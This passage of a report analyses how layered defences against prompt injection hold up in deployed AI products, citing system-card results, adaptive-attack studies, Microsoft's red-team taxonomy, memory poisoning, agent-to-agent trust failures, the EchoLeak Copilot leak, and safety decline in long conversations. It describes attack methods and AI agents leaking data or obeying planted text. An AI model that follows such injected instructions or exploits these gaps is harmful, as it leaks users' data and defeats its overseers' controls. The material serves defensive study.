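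The lower rows are much less encouraging. On a desktop, the probes made little difference. In coding, they cut the rate for Opus 5 to a fifth of its original level, but the stronger attacker still broke every scenario within 200 attempts. These rows test one added layer, while the browser rows test two, and the attackers also differed, so the table cannot show how much of the browser result came from the action classifier. Anthropic did not test the browser with probes alone, although Claude Cowork, the product it tested, always runs at least the probes.

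In July Anthropic wrote that the two parts of auto mode "fail independently" because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. An attack does have to get past both, but that difference doesn't make their errors statistically independent. For example, an email that asks for a routine payment but gives the wrong account number might get past both, because the email may not look like an injected instruction and the payment may not look dangerous. To check for independence, Anthropic would need to publish results for each part alone on the same attacks.

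### A safeguard that made attacks easier

Fable 5.1 also has classifiers to detect requests involving cyberattacks or biological weapons. When the cyber classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer it instead. This reduces the risk that someone will use the stronger model to break into computers. But coding tasks often trigger the classifier, and Opus 4.8 is easier to manipulate through prompt injection.

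In September, Anthropic included these handovers in its prompt injection tests for the first time. With the older of two automated attackers, 9.26 percent of coding attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95 percent of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and failed on all 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. The requests Fable 5.1 answered are not a random sample of the attacks, because the classifier had already diverted those that looked most like hacking.

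The older attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56 percent in the July card to 2.68 percent in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57 percent of the requests sent to Opus 5. The rate against Sonnet 5, which passed no requests to another model, stayed at about 0.3 percent. The handovers to Opus 4.8 therefore probably explain most of the rise for Opus 5.

The effect of handovers depended on the task. On a Gray Swan benchmark that also covers other tools and desktop use, attacks succeeded about equally often whether Fable 5.1 or its replacement answered. But in the browser, handovers accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without auto mode. The only attack to get past auto mode in the September tests also followed a handover, from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another. Until it fixes the problem, a developer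 who tested Fable 5.1 without the cyber classifier would overestimate the finished product's resistance to injection.

Other leading developers have published less of the data needed for such checks. According to VentureBeat, Google's card for Gemini 3 reported improvements over earlier models and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores, but neither gave rates by surface. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers for the original GPT-5, but hours of testing do not measure how many attacks each safeguard stopped.

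### Zero failures in 129 scenarios

The browser result of zero holds only with auto mode on, as The Decoder explains in the article that suggests, based on this result, that Opus 5 may have solved the problem. Even with auto mode on, the number of scenarios limits what the result can show.

If an attack would work in a true share *p* of scenarios, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)^129, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 2.3 percent. The test therefore rules out failure rates above 2.3 percent, or about one scenario in 43, at 95 percent confidence. For the 110 scenarios in the Fable 5.1 test, the bound is 2.7 percent. Opus 4.8's single failure in 129 gives an upper bound of 3.6 percent, so the difference between one failure and none is weak evidence that Opus 5 is safer with auto mode on.

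It is safer to base the bound for Opus 5 on the number of scenarios than on the number of attempts, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the bound to 0.23 percent per attempt. Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a failure to support a bound of 0.1 percent per scenario.

The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of those that matter. But Anthropic curated them and made sure that the model always encountered the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. The test was easier in another respect, because the attacks were designed for Opus 4.7 and nobody revised them to defeat Opus 5 with auto mode. The bound therefore applies to attacks like those in the test, with up to ten attempts each, and not to an attacker who studies the finished product.

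The coding tests again show how much a new attacker can change the results. In July, 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without probes, and in September the stronger attacker succeeded 90.93 percent of the time. Some of that increase may have come from the handovers to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic reports that attacks also worked on Opus 5 itself. Anthropic calls the new test "highly permissive" because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually do not know the exact setting in advance, and they risk discovery with each attempt.

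A public bug bounty, in which people attack the current model directly, would be closer to an adaptive test. Anthropic reported results from such a bounty in earlier system cards, but was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it released the model.

### Defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers had mostly tested such defences on fixed lists of old attacks or with weak automated methods. The team used stronger automated attacks that could revise their attempts, and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

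The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, rose from 2 to 96 percent on a benchmark of agent tasks. Spotlighting and a similar defence had let through as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95 percent of adaptive ones. One detector, PIGuard, did somewhat better but failed against 71 percent. The human competitors collectively found successful attacks in every case examined. An automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected group of these scenarios and defences, though the hundreds of people had more chances to find a successful attack.

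These results discredit most of the near-zero figures, but they do not show that a layered product would fail 90 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues mainly tested each defence in isolation, and they gave the attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether an attack was possible. They did not measure the resources an attack would need. Their automated attacker also received the confidence scores of the detectors it was attacking, which a product would not normally reveal. None of the 12 defences limited what an agent had permission to do.

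Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past several guardrails combined, and conclude that adding more detectors does not solve the problem. This is a reason to doubt a stack of similar filters, but it is weaker evidence about a stack that also limits permissions, since even a perfectly disguised email cannot make an assistant use a tool it does not have.

Bayoumi and colleagues built a layered defence in 2026 that allows a more direct test. They first attacked each defence with one fixed prompt per request, then let a language model write and revise up to ten prompts. The table gives the share of the 300 harmful requests that succeeded.

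| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten adaptive attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest rate of successful attacks in every column, so stacking helped even against an attacker who kept trying. On Llama, it reduced successful attacks by 82 percent in the fixed test and 75 percent in the adaptive one. On Qwen, the reductions were 71 and 39 percent. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the weaker result to Qwen's judgement of its own answers. Even on Llama, the advantage over the self-reminder alone was small and could be due to chance.

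Fixed tests could also mislead a developer about which defence to choose. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder looked almost equally good against fixed prompts, but the adaptive attacker defeated spotlighting about twice as often as it defeated the self-reminder.

Most of the rise seems to have come from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, the fixed prompts defeated the layered defence on 11. The attacker succeeded on 41 when it knew only that each attempt had failed, and on 48 when it could read the model's replies. Making refusals less informative would probably help little, while limiting repeated attempts might help more. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the study tested jailbreaks, so its rates are a poor estimate for a leading developer's email assistant.

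*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 defences for web agents that work only from screenshots and 11 for web agents that also receive a list of the page's clickable elements. The attacks looked like ordinary pop-up notices, with a harmful destination that did not appear in the agent's view of the page. After up to ten rounds of revision for each page and defence, the attacks succeeded in about 92 percent of runs for both kinds of agent.

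This average is weaker evidence about adaptation than it appears, because the pop-ups had already succeeded in 92.0 percent of runs on undefended screenshot agents and 89.3 percent on the other undefended agents before any revision. Most of the defences barely lowered those rates. They failed to detect the new kind of attack at all, although several stopped nearly all of an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their harmful purpose.

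Adapting the attack raised success rates most against defences that had initially worked. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, held the success rate of attacks on screenshot agents to 24.3 percent, but this rose to 78.3 percent after the attacker adapted. DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, allowed 60.9 percent of attacks at first and 88.3 percent after the attacker adapted. Zhang and colleagues tested the defences separately and used a fairly small model, so their results don't show how well a stronger model with several of these defences would do.

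### The price in blocked requests

Extra layers also block legitimate work. If three layers each wrongly stop 2 percent of ordinary emails, independently of one another, together they stop 5.9 percent. The false alarm rates of the layers nearly add up, while their miss rates multiply. Because most mail is harmless, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more interruptions than real detections. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary mail raises about 100 false alarms for every hostile email.

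After Zhang and colleagues retrained an existing detector on their attack pages, the success rate of the unrevised pop-ups fell to zero for both kinds of agent. But the detector's false alarm rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1 percent to 38.9 percent for screenshot agents and 76.7 percent for the others. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general more than to detect attacks. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs on agents that could read the list of page elements.

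Leading developers also accept that safeguards make their models somewhat less useful. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. The safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and on average they trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, including those where the intervention is justified. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, compares Anthropic's own benchmark results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

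The protection gained for each wrongly refused request tends to shrink as a developer adds layers. Bayoumi and colleagues tested their defences on 250 safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones, which models refuse much more often than ordinary requests. Layering the defences raised refusals of these prompts from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 percent on Llama. For each additional percentage point of wrongful refusals on Qwen, adaptive attack success fell by 11.7 points with the self-reminder, 6.3 with spotlighting and 2.9 with the full stack.

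The changes to the prompt caused 33 of the layered defence's 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 60 of 64 on Llama, and the check on the model's answer caused the rest. But the changes to the prompt also provided most of the protection in the fixed test. On Qwen, they lowered attack success by 15.7 points, and the check lowered it by a further 8.6. Bayoumi and colleagues think a configuration with fewer wrongful refusals may be possible, but they report no results for the check by itself.

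## Which failures remain in deployed applications, and why

The tests of stacked safeguards mostly deliver an attack in one piece, such as a web page or a single request, and check whether it works. Many of the failures that remain in finished products build up over several steps or sessions, or pass from one part of the application to another. Each part still works exactly as it did when its developers tested it, and some of these failures occur without an attacker.

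### A year of attacks on deployed agents

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a list of ways agents can fail. The list was largely a forecast, based on early tests and interviews with people who build agents. The team then spent twelve months attacking deployed agents, and in June 2026 it added seven types of failure in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. The table pairs each type with an invented example involving the email assistant.

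| Failure type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A third-party component, such as a plugin or prompt template, brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour | An add-on for sorting mail changes how the assistant treats invoices |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | The assistant sets out to settle a complaint and ends up securing a refund nobody is owed |
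| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permission it lacks, and another agent accepts the claim | The agent that reads mail reports that the finance department has approved a payment |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | A picture in a newsletter redirects an assistant that works from screenshots |
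| Session context contamination | Early material biases later reasoning without setting off a check at any step | A report read in the morning tilts a comparison of suppliers in the afternoon |
| MCP or plugin abuse | A tool's description, or the server behind it, gives the agent instructions | A calendar tool's description changes how the assistant uses the address book |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, prompt structure or approval rules | The assistant lists its internal functions for a stranger |

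The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard led by Anthropic. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes it as a common interface for connecting models to outside tools and data.

Microsoft describes how often its testers exploited these weaknesses but gives no numbers. They got past human approval at "very high frequency", so developers should not rely on it as the last safeguard. Prompt injection and memory poisoning both occurred at "high frequency", often together. Contaminated sessions and gradual escalation were "highly effective", and many of the most damaging attacks depended on details that the agent had disclosed. In several tests, outside material led to data theft or access to further systems without anyone doing more than starting the agent.

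The agents were already in use, presumably with their planned safeguards on, so these failures remained despite mitigation. But without the number of agents or attempts, readers cannot turn "high frequency" into a rate or compare it with the rates Anthropic publishes. Microsoft also says some of these failures "will not be surfaced by model-level evaluation alone". This is plausible, because a model tested by itself has no other agents to deceive it, but Microsoft has not published a comparison showing that the same failures went undetected when models were tested for them.

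### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Suppose someone gets the email assistant to copy a confidential contract into an empty project folder and, an hour later, to share the folder with an outside consultant. Staff copy files and share folders every day, so the model's safety training gives it no reason to refuse either request. The application's permission check also allows both, because it examines each action separately and only the combination leaks the contract.

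Microsoft's testers used chains like this, in which no single step clearly called for review. Detecting them requires analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems they attacked could not do. Rules that follow the data, like those in FIDES, suit this problem better than rules about single actions, because they could block the sharing step. They can do so only if somebody labelled the contract as confidential and the label stays attached when the contract is copied.

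Goal hijacking is harder to catch with labels, because the agent may handle no secret data. An assistant meant to settle complaints has its developer's permission to issue refunds and no obvious reason to refuse one. Comparing the result with the user's original request might reveal the change of goal, but only if the request was specific, and a request like "Settle this complaint" allows many outcomes.

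Ordinary use can also produce outputs that are harmless individually but harmful together. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test of an image generator with prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. A filter that checks one image at a time would pass a picture of a male boss with a female secretary, because the stereotype is visible only in the counts across many images. The paper does not report the proportions, but the method shows why a red team has to repeat harmless requests as well as try hostile ones. A developer could reduce the bias by retraining the model or varying the prompts it receives, and would have to count again to see whether the change worked.

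### Long conversations

Bing's chat feature failed in long conversations soon after its limited preview began in February 2023, even though Microsoft had red teamed both GPT-4 and the application. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts to preview users, reported after the first week that Bing could become repetitive or adopt a tone its designers had not intended in sessions of 15 or more questions. According to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*, Bing insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and told another that their marriage was unhappy.

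Microsoft suggested that a long chat history could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Some users had provoked it on purpose, but both can happen without bad intent. The existing safeguards were poorly suited to these problems. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not teach it to keep track of a long chat, and a filter for hateful or violent text is unlikely to block a sulky argument about the date.

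The testers missed the problem because they rarely talked to Bing for that long. Microsoft wrote that such sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that it had opened the preview to find unusual uses. Only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages, so even a random sample of real chats would have contained few long ones.

Microsoft responded by limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the history. Users asked for longer chats, and within days the company raised the limits to six and 60 and added a turn counter. The cap prevented the long conversations that exposed the model's weakness but did not fix the weakness itself. The reported danger point was 15 questions, so five turns left a wide margin, but the limit also restricted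 people who had a good use for a long conversation.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, later measured how far safety can fall when a user keeps pressing. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate classifier judged every reply. For short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every turn and followed all the branches. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier judged safe.

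| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A test of only the first replies would have rated all three models as fairly safe or better. Most of the decline in safety came within six replies, which is within the range of existing multi-turn tests, but the decline continued well beyond that range. The simulated user's messages generally became milder over the conversations, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the assistant's earlier concessions stay in the text it continues and make further concessions more likely. A filter that reads only the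 latest message would miss this, because that message may seem harmless without the history.

The experiment had no equally long conversations in which the user did not push, so it cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. It also relied on one automated judge. There is evidence that length alone can have the opposite effect. *Persistent Personas* (2025) found that models told to play a character became safer as the dialogue went on, approaching the safety of the same models without a character, but also played the character less faithfully. Perhaps long conversations weaken whatever instructions a model starts with. That would improve safety when those instructions made the model less safe, and reduce it when a product relies on its system prompt for protection.

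An attacker can exploit the same dependence on history by planting material early. If a shared report describes one supplier as already vetted, the email assistant may favour that supplier when the user asks for a comparison hours later. The report contains no command that a model trained against injections would recognise, and both the report and the recommendation look ordinary to the input and output filters. Microsoft recommends recording where each piece of context came from, keeping outside material separate from trusted instructions, and limiting how much of it can influence a session. Bing's turn limit partly did the last of these, although Microsoft introduced it for a different reason.

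### People in distress

Some people who have long conversations with a chatbot are in distress and are not trying to defeat its safeguards. In conversations of several turns, Microsoft's red team has played a user who had lost a loved one, one who wanted mental health advice, and one who expressed an intention to self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues list improper safety training as the weakness behind this kind of failure and a possible effect on the user's wellbeing as the harm, but they give no failure rates.

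The tests are hard to score. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. A reply can also harm a grieving person without containing any forbidden content. In January 2025 the team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines to describe each situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harm by severity.

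OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the safeguards ChatGPT had in August 2025. The company had trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm, respond supportively and refer people to a crisis line. Classifiers blocked replies that violated this training, and the product suggested a break during very long sessions. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

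The classifiers were meant to catch such an answer, but OpenAI found that they sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. Safeguards that each worked in a short test could therefore both fail late in the same conversation. Neither safeguard had much to act on with other warning signs. In OpenAI's example, a user who has not slept for two nights says enthusiastically that they can drive around the clock. The user makes no dangerous request for the model to refuse, and a model that responds with friendly curiosity could reinforce the idea.

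OpenAI then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of suicide-related replies meeting the company's standard rose from 77 to 91 percent after an update, and that OpenAI estimated reliability in long, difficult conversations at above 95 percent.

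Some risks become clear only across separate conversations. A person may reveal an intention in one and ask a seemingly innocent question in another. For these cases, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", which are short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier parts of a single conversation.

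In tests of long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, the rate of safe responses improved by 50 percent. OpenAI gives no starting rate, but it must have been at most two-thirds, because 1.5 times anything higher would exceed 100 percent. The company designed these tests to be hard, so the result need not conflict with the earlier 95 percent, but a high score on one set of long conversations did not rule out many failures on another. Across separate chats, the improvement was 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for threats to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes about the user.

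### Text that stays in memory

Memory can carry both warning signs and an attacker's text from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely states that the user likes to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the statement as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the model's context.

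By then the text has lost the signs that made it suspicious. Training against prompt injection makes a model less likely to follow instructions in outside content, but the application now presents this instruction as something the user wants. The mail filter could have stopped the email only when it arrived. A test that ends with the first session also misses the later harm, and may count the defence as successful if the assistant did nothing wrong in that session.

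MemoryDojo is a benchmark that measures whether poisoned text enters an agent's memory, whether the agent retrieves it later, and whether the agent then does what the attacker wanted. It joins simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences of sessions, with up to 60 tasks in a sequence. Some sequences begin with dozens of unrelated past conversations. The attacker can add text to the result of only one tool call.

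Yang and colleagues use two scores for the last stage. The first is the share of sequences in which the attack succeeds at least once after the first exposure, and the second is the share of all later tasks in which it succeeds. The two can differ widely. If ten sequences each have eight later tasks, and the attack succeeds once in each of five sequences, the first score is 50 percent and the second is 6.25 percent (5 of 80 tasks). The first score is more useful to a company worried about a single stolen file.

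All five memory systems in the study were susceptible, to differing degrees. Adapting the attack to the memory system increased success by about 2 to 31 percent. The study also found that poisoned text can spread. An agent that acts on a false preference may save a record of what it did, so deleting the original entry may leave copies behind.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that checking each memory before saving it becomes much less effective once attacks go beyond directly corrupting a record. According to Yang and colleagues, that benchmark includes records that are harmless when saved and become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or a later event triggers them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

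Some of the most alarming figures call for caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack reportedly inserted text into memory more than 95 percent of the time and achieved its goal more than 70 percent of the time on most datasets, but largely under idealised conditions.

Legitimate businesses are already trying milder versions on the public to promote themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, all intended to make AI assistants remember a business as a trusted source. The prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page and opened the reader's own assistant with the request already filled in. Because the request appears to come from the user and remembering a source is a normal task, neither refusal training nor a filter on outside documents is likely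 to stop it. Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many changed an assistant's memory. Some attempts that had worked earlier no longer did.

Microsoft recommended outside validation for every memory update, limits on which components can reach the memory, and a fixed format for what it stores when it released the first taxonomy. For the email assistant, a fixed format might allow a preferred language or signature but no rule about forwarding mail. That would prevent the invoice attack, but it would also stop users from saving forwarding rules they wanted. Many products let users inspect and delete memories, but someone who clicked a summary button weeks ago may not know there is anything to look for.

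### Trusting other agents and tools

A larger product may divide its work among several agents, one of which, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the others. Suppose the agent that reads email has no permission to make payments, but the orchestrator does. A hostile email causes the reading agent to report that the finance department has approved an invoice. The orchestrator accepts the report and pays the invoice.

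Neither agent exceeded its permissions, but the orchestrator used its own on behalf of someone who lacked them. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority in this way a confused deputy. Safety training does not help much, because a model cannot verify from a message's wording who sent it or what the sender is allowed to do. A filter on the product's inputs and outputs may never inspect the messages between its agents.

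Microsoft recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically and that orchestrators refuse to grant extra permissions based only on an agent's claim. These measures stop impostors, but they would not be enough in the invoice example, where a genuine agent passes on a false statement. The orchestrator should also confirm the approval in the finance system.

Tool descriptions create a similar problem. An agent decides which tool to use by reading a short description written by the tool's maker. If the description contains extra instructions, the model may follow them, since it is meant to be guided by the description. A security scan of the tool's code may find nothing because the code is sound. Testing each tool separately is not enough, because one malicious server can also change how an agent uses tools from other, trustworthy servers.

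Developers can check who published a tool, scan its description for hidden instructions, pin the version they use and review any changes. But a verified publisher can still write a harmful description, and scanners, like other filters, have difficulty recognising manipulation. Limits on what the agent can do still help if both checks fail.

The scale of this problem is hard to judge from published counts. Microsoft cites 99 officially catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025 and 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. The plugins included conventional malware that stole passwords, so these totals don't show how often a poisoned description misled a model.

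Agents can also mislead one another by accident. Gradient Institute (2025) lists cascading reliability failures and communication failures among the ways groups of agents go wrong. If one agent drops the word "not" from a customer's message, a second may book the appointment that the customer declined and a third may send a confirmation, even though both correctly followed the text they received. If a task passes through ten agents that are each right 98 percent of the time, the final result is right only 82 percent of the time, assuming that errors are independent and any error spoils the result. A developer can shorten the chain or have the last agent check the customer's original message, but better refusal training or a stricter filter would not help.

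### Details that help the next attack

An agent may reveal the names of its tools, the structure of its system prompt, how its memory works, or its rules for when to ask permission. Microsoft considers such leaks mostly an embarrassment in a simple chatbot. In an agent, an attacker can use them to learn which functions exist and which actions will run without permission. Microsoft's testers often obtained these details just by asking.

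Model-level tests are unlikely to find this failure, because a tester who writes a stand-in system prompt has no real details for the model to disclose. Safety training and the product's output filter both focus on harmful content, and a list of functions is not harmful in itself. Users also have good reasons to ask an assistant what it can do, so a developer cannot just block the subject.

Microsoft wants red teams to test for disclosure, but its June 2026 summary includes no separate control for it. Developers can keep passwords and internal addresses out of the prompt and have the agent describe its abilities in general terms. It is probably safer still to assume that attackers will learn the design, and to enforce the important limits in software that still works when they do.

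### EchoLeak

Three application-level safeguards failed together in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs privately told Microsoft that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential information. The victim did not have to click anything. The leak could happen when the victim asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public sources.

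Copilot's prompt injection classifier did not flag the email. Its link filter did not remove every outside address from its answers, and the browser rule that restricted where the page could load content from still left a way to send data out of the company. The underlying problem was that Copilot mixed instructions and data in one prompt, which put an outsider's text alongside the company's confidential information.

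Testing the model alone could not have revealed the leak, because it depended on how the interface and the browser displayed the answer. Testing each safeguard separately could also have missed it, since each one stopped the more obvious attempts.

Microsoft reported some repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes certain links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict its use of external messages.

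Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of its kind in a deployed product. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. These leaks occur in systems that combine private data, text from an attacker and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three would prevent the leak. For example, EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used outside email to answer questions about internal projects, but Copilot would also have ignored useful messages from customers and suppliers.

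A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described its approach to prompt injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It prefers deterministic defences where possible, and says that when someone reports a route for stealing data, it also blocks variants of that route. EchoLeak shows a limit of this approach, because the link filter and the browser rule were deterministic but guaranteed protection only against the routes they covered.

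In July 2026, Microsoft's email security service began looking for messages that try to manipulate AI assistants and quarantining those it identifies with high confidence (Microsoft, 2026). Quarantined messages cannot enter Copilot's prompt or memory, but a message worded like ordinary business mail may still get through, as the EchoLeak email did.

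## How remaining failures are mapped

A red-teaming exercise on an email assistant may produce hundreds of transcripts in which the assistant fails. The company still needs to know which failures happen with every safeguard on, which part of the product allows them, and who has to act. To find out, the team has to record its findings in a single format, trace each failure to a part of the product, and measure how often it still occurs.

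### Microsoft's recording scheme

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the form that Microsoft's AI Red Team uses. The table shows this form filled in for two of their examples, the scammer's email and the test of an image generator for gender bias.

| Field | What the team records | Scam email | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that summarises email | A text-to-image generator |
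| Actor | The person the testers play | A scammer | An average user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods used and the steps that reproduce it | An instruction hidden in an email | Ordinary access to the model, with prompts that mention people but not their gender |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the failure possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | Model bias |
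| Impact | The harm that could follow | Stolen data or installed malware | Images that may reinforce stereotypes |
| Mitigation | What would reduce the risk | Left to the product team | Left to the product team |

Where possible, Microsoft's red team takes the names of tactics and techniques from two public catalogues from the non-profit MITRE, ATT&CK for conventional attacks and ATLAS for attacks on AI. A finding can involve several techniques, weaknesses and impacts, and one weakness may need several mitigations. The five published case studies have no entry for mitigation because the red team finds risks and the product teams fix them.

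Because it has an actor field, the same form can record both attacks and accidents. In the image test, for example, a user who asks for a picture of a secretary talking to a boss does nothing wrong. The test's 50 images per prompt can reveal a strong bias but may leave a moderate one in doubt. If 45 of the 50 secretaries were women, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from 78 to 97 percent, which is clear evidence of a skew. If 30 were women, the interval would run from 45 to 74 percent, which includes an even split.

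The vocabulary describes attackers better than ordinary users. The form lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic for the test of a chatbot with a user in distress, although someone who talks about harming themselves isn't trying to evade anything. Entries in the weakness field also vary in how specific they are. The entry for the outdated video component is CWE-918, from a public catalogue of software flaws, which an engineer can use to work out what kind of repair to look for. Two jailbreaks are labelled "insufficient safety training", which could describe almost any harmful answer.

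The form has no separate fields for how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, or who must fix it. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask other teams to treat the scheme as modular and to develop tools that make findings easier to track, so a product team can keep the existing fields and add its own.

### Repeating a failure with each safeguard off

To fill in the weakness field, the team needs to know which part of the product should have stopped the failure. To find out, it can repeat the failure in a test copy of the product with fake mailboxes, switching off each safeguard one at a time.

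Suppose the email assistant has three safeguards against a hidden instruction that puts a bad link in the summary: a filter on incoming mail, a warning in the system prompt, and software that removes outside links from summaries. The team sends the same 200 hostile emails through each setup. These results are invented.

| Setup | Summaries with a bad link |
|---|---|
| All three safeguards on | 6 of 200 |
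| Mail filter off | 6 of 200 |
| Warning off | 17 of 200 |
| Link remover off | 76 of 200 |
| Only the mail filter on | 121 of 200 |
| All three off | 124 of 200 |

The link remover stops most of the bad links, since their number rises from 6 to 76 without it. It is the last safeguard before the user sees the summary, so the six remaining links suggest a gap in it.

Switching off the mail filter changes nothing, so either the filter misses these emails or the other safeguards catch everything it would have caught. In the run with only the filter on, it prevents just three of 124 failures, which shows that it misses most of these emails. The team has therefore found a second problem, which the other safeguards had been hiding.

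Some failures disappear when a safeguard is turned off, which suggests that the safeguard caused them. Anthropic's cyber classifier, which passed some requests to a model that was easier to manipulate, should show this pattern. Other failures are equally common in every setup. If the assistant drops the word "not" from a summary as often with all safeguards on as with all of them off, none of them addresses the problem, and the map should record a missing safeguard instead of a broken one.

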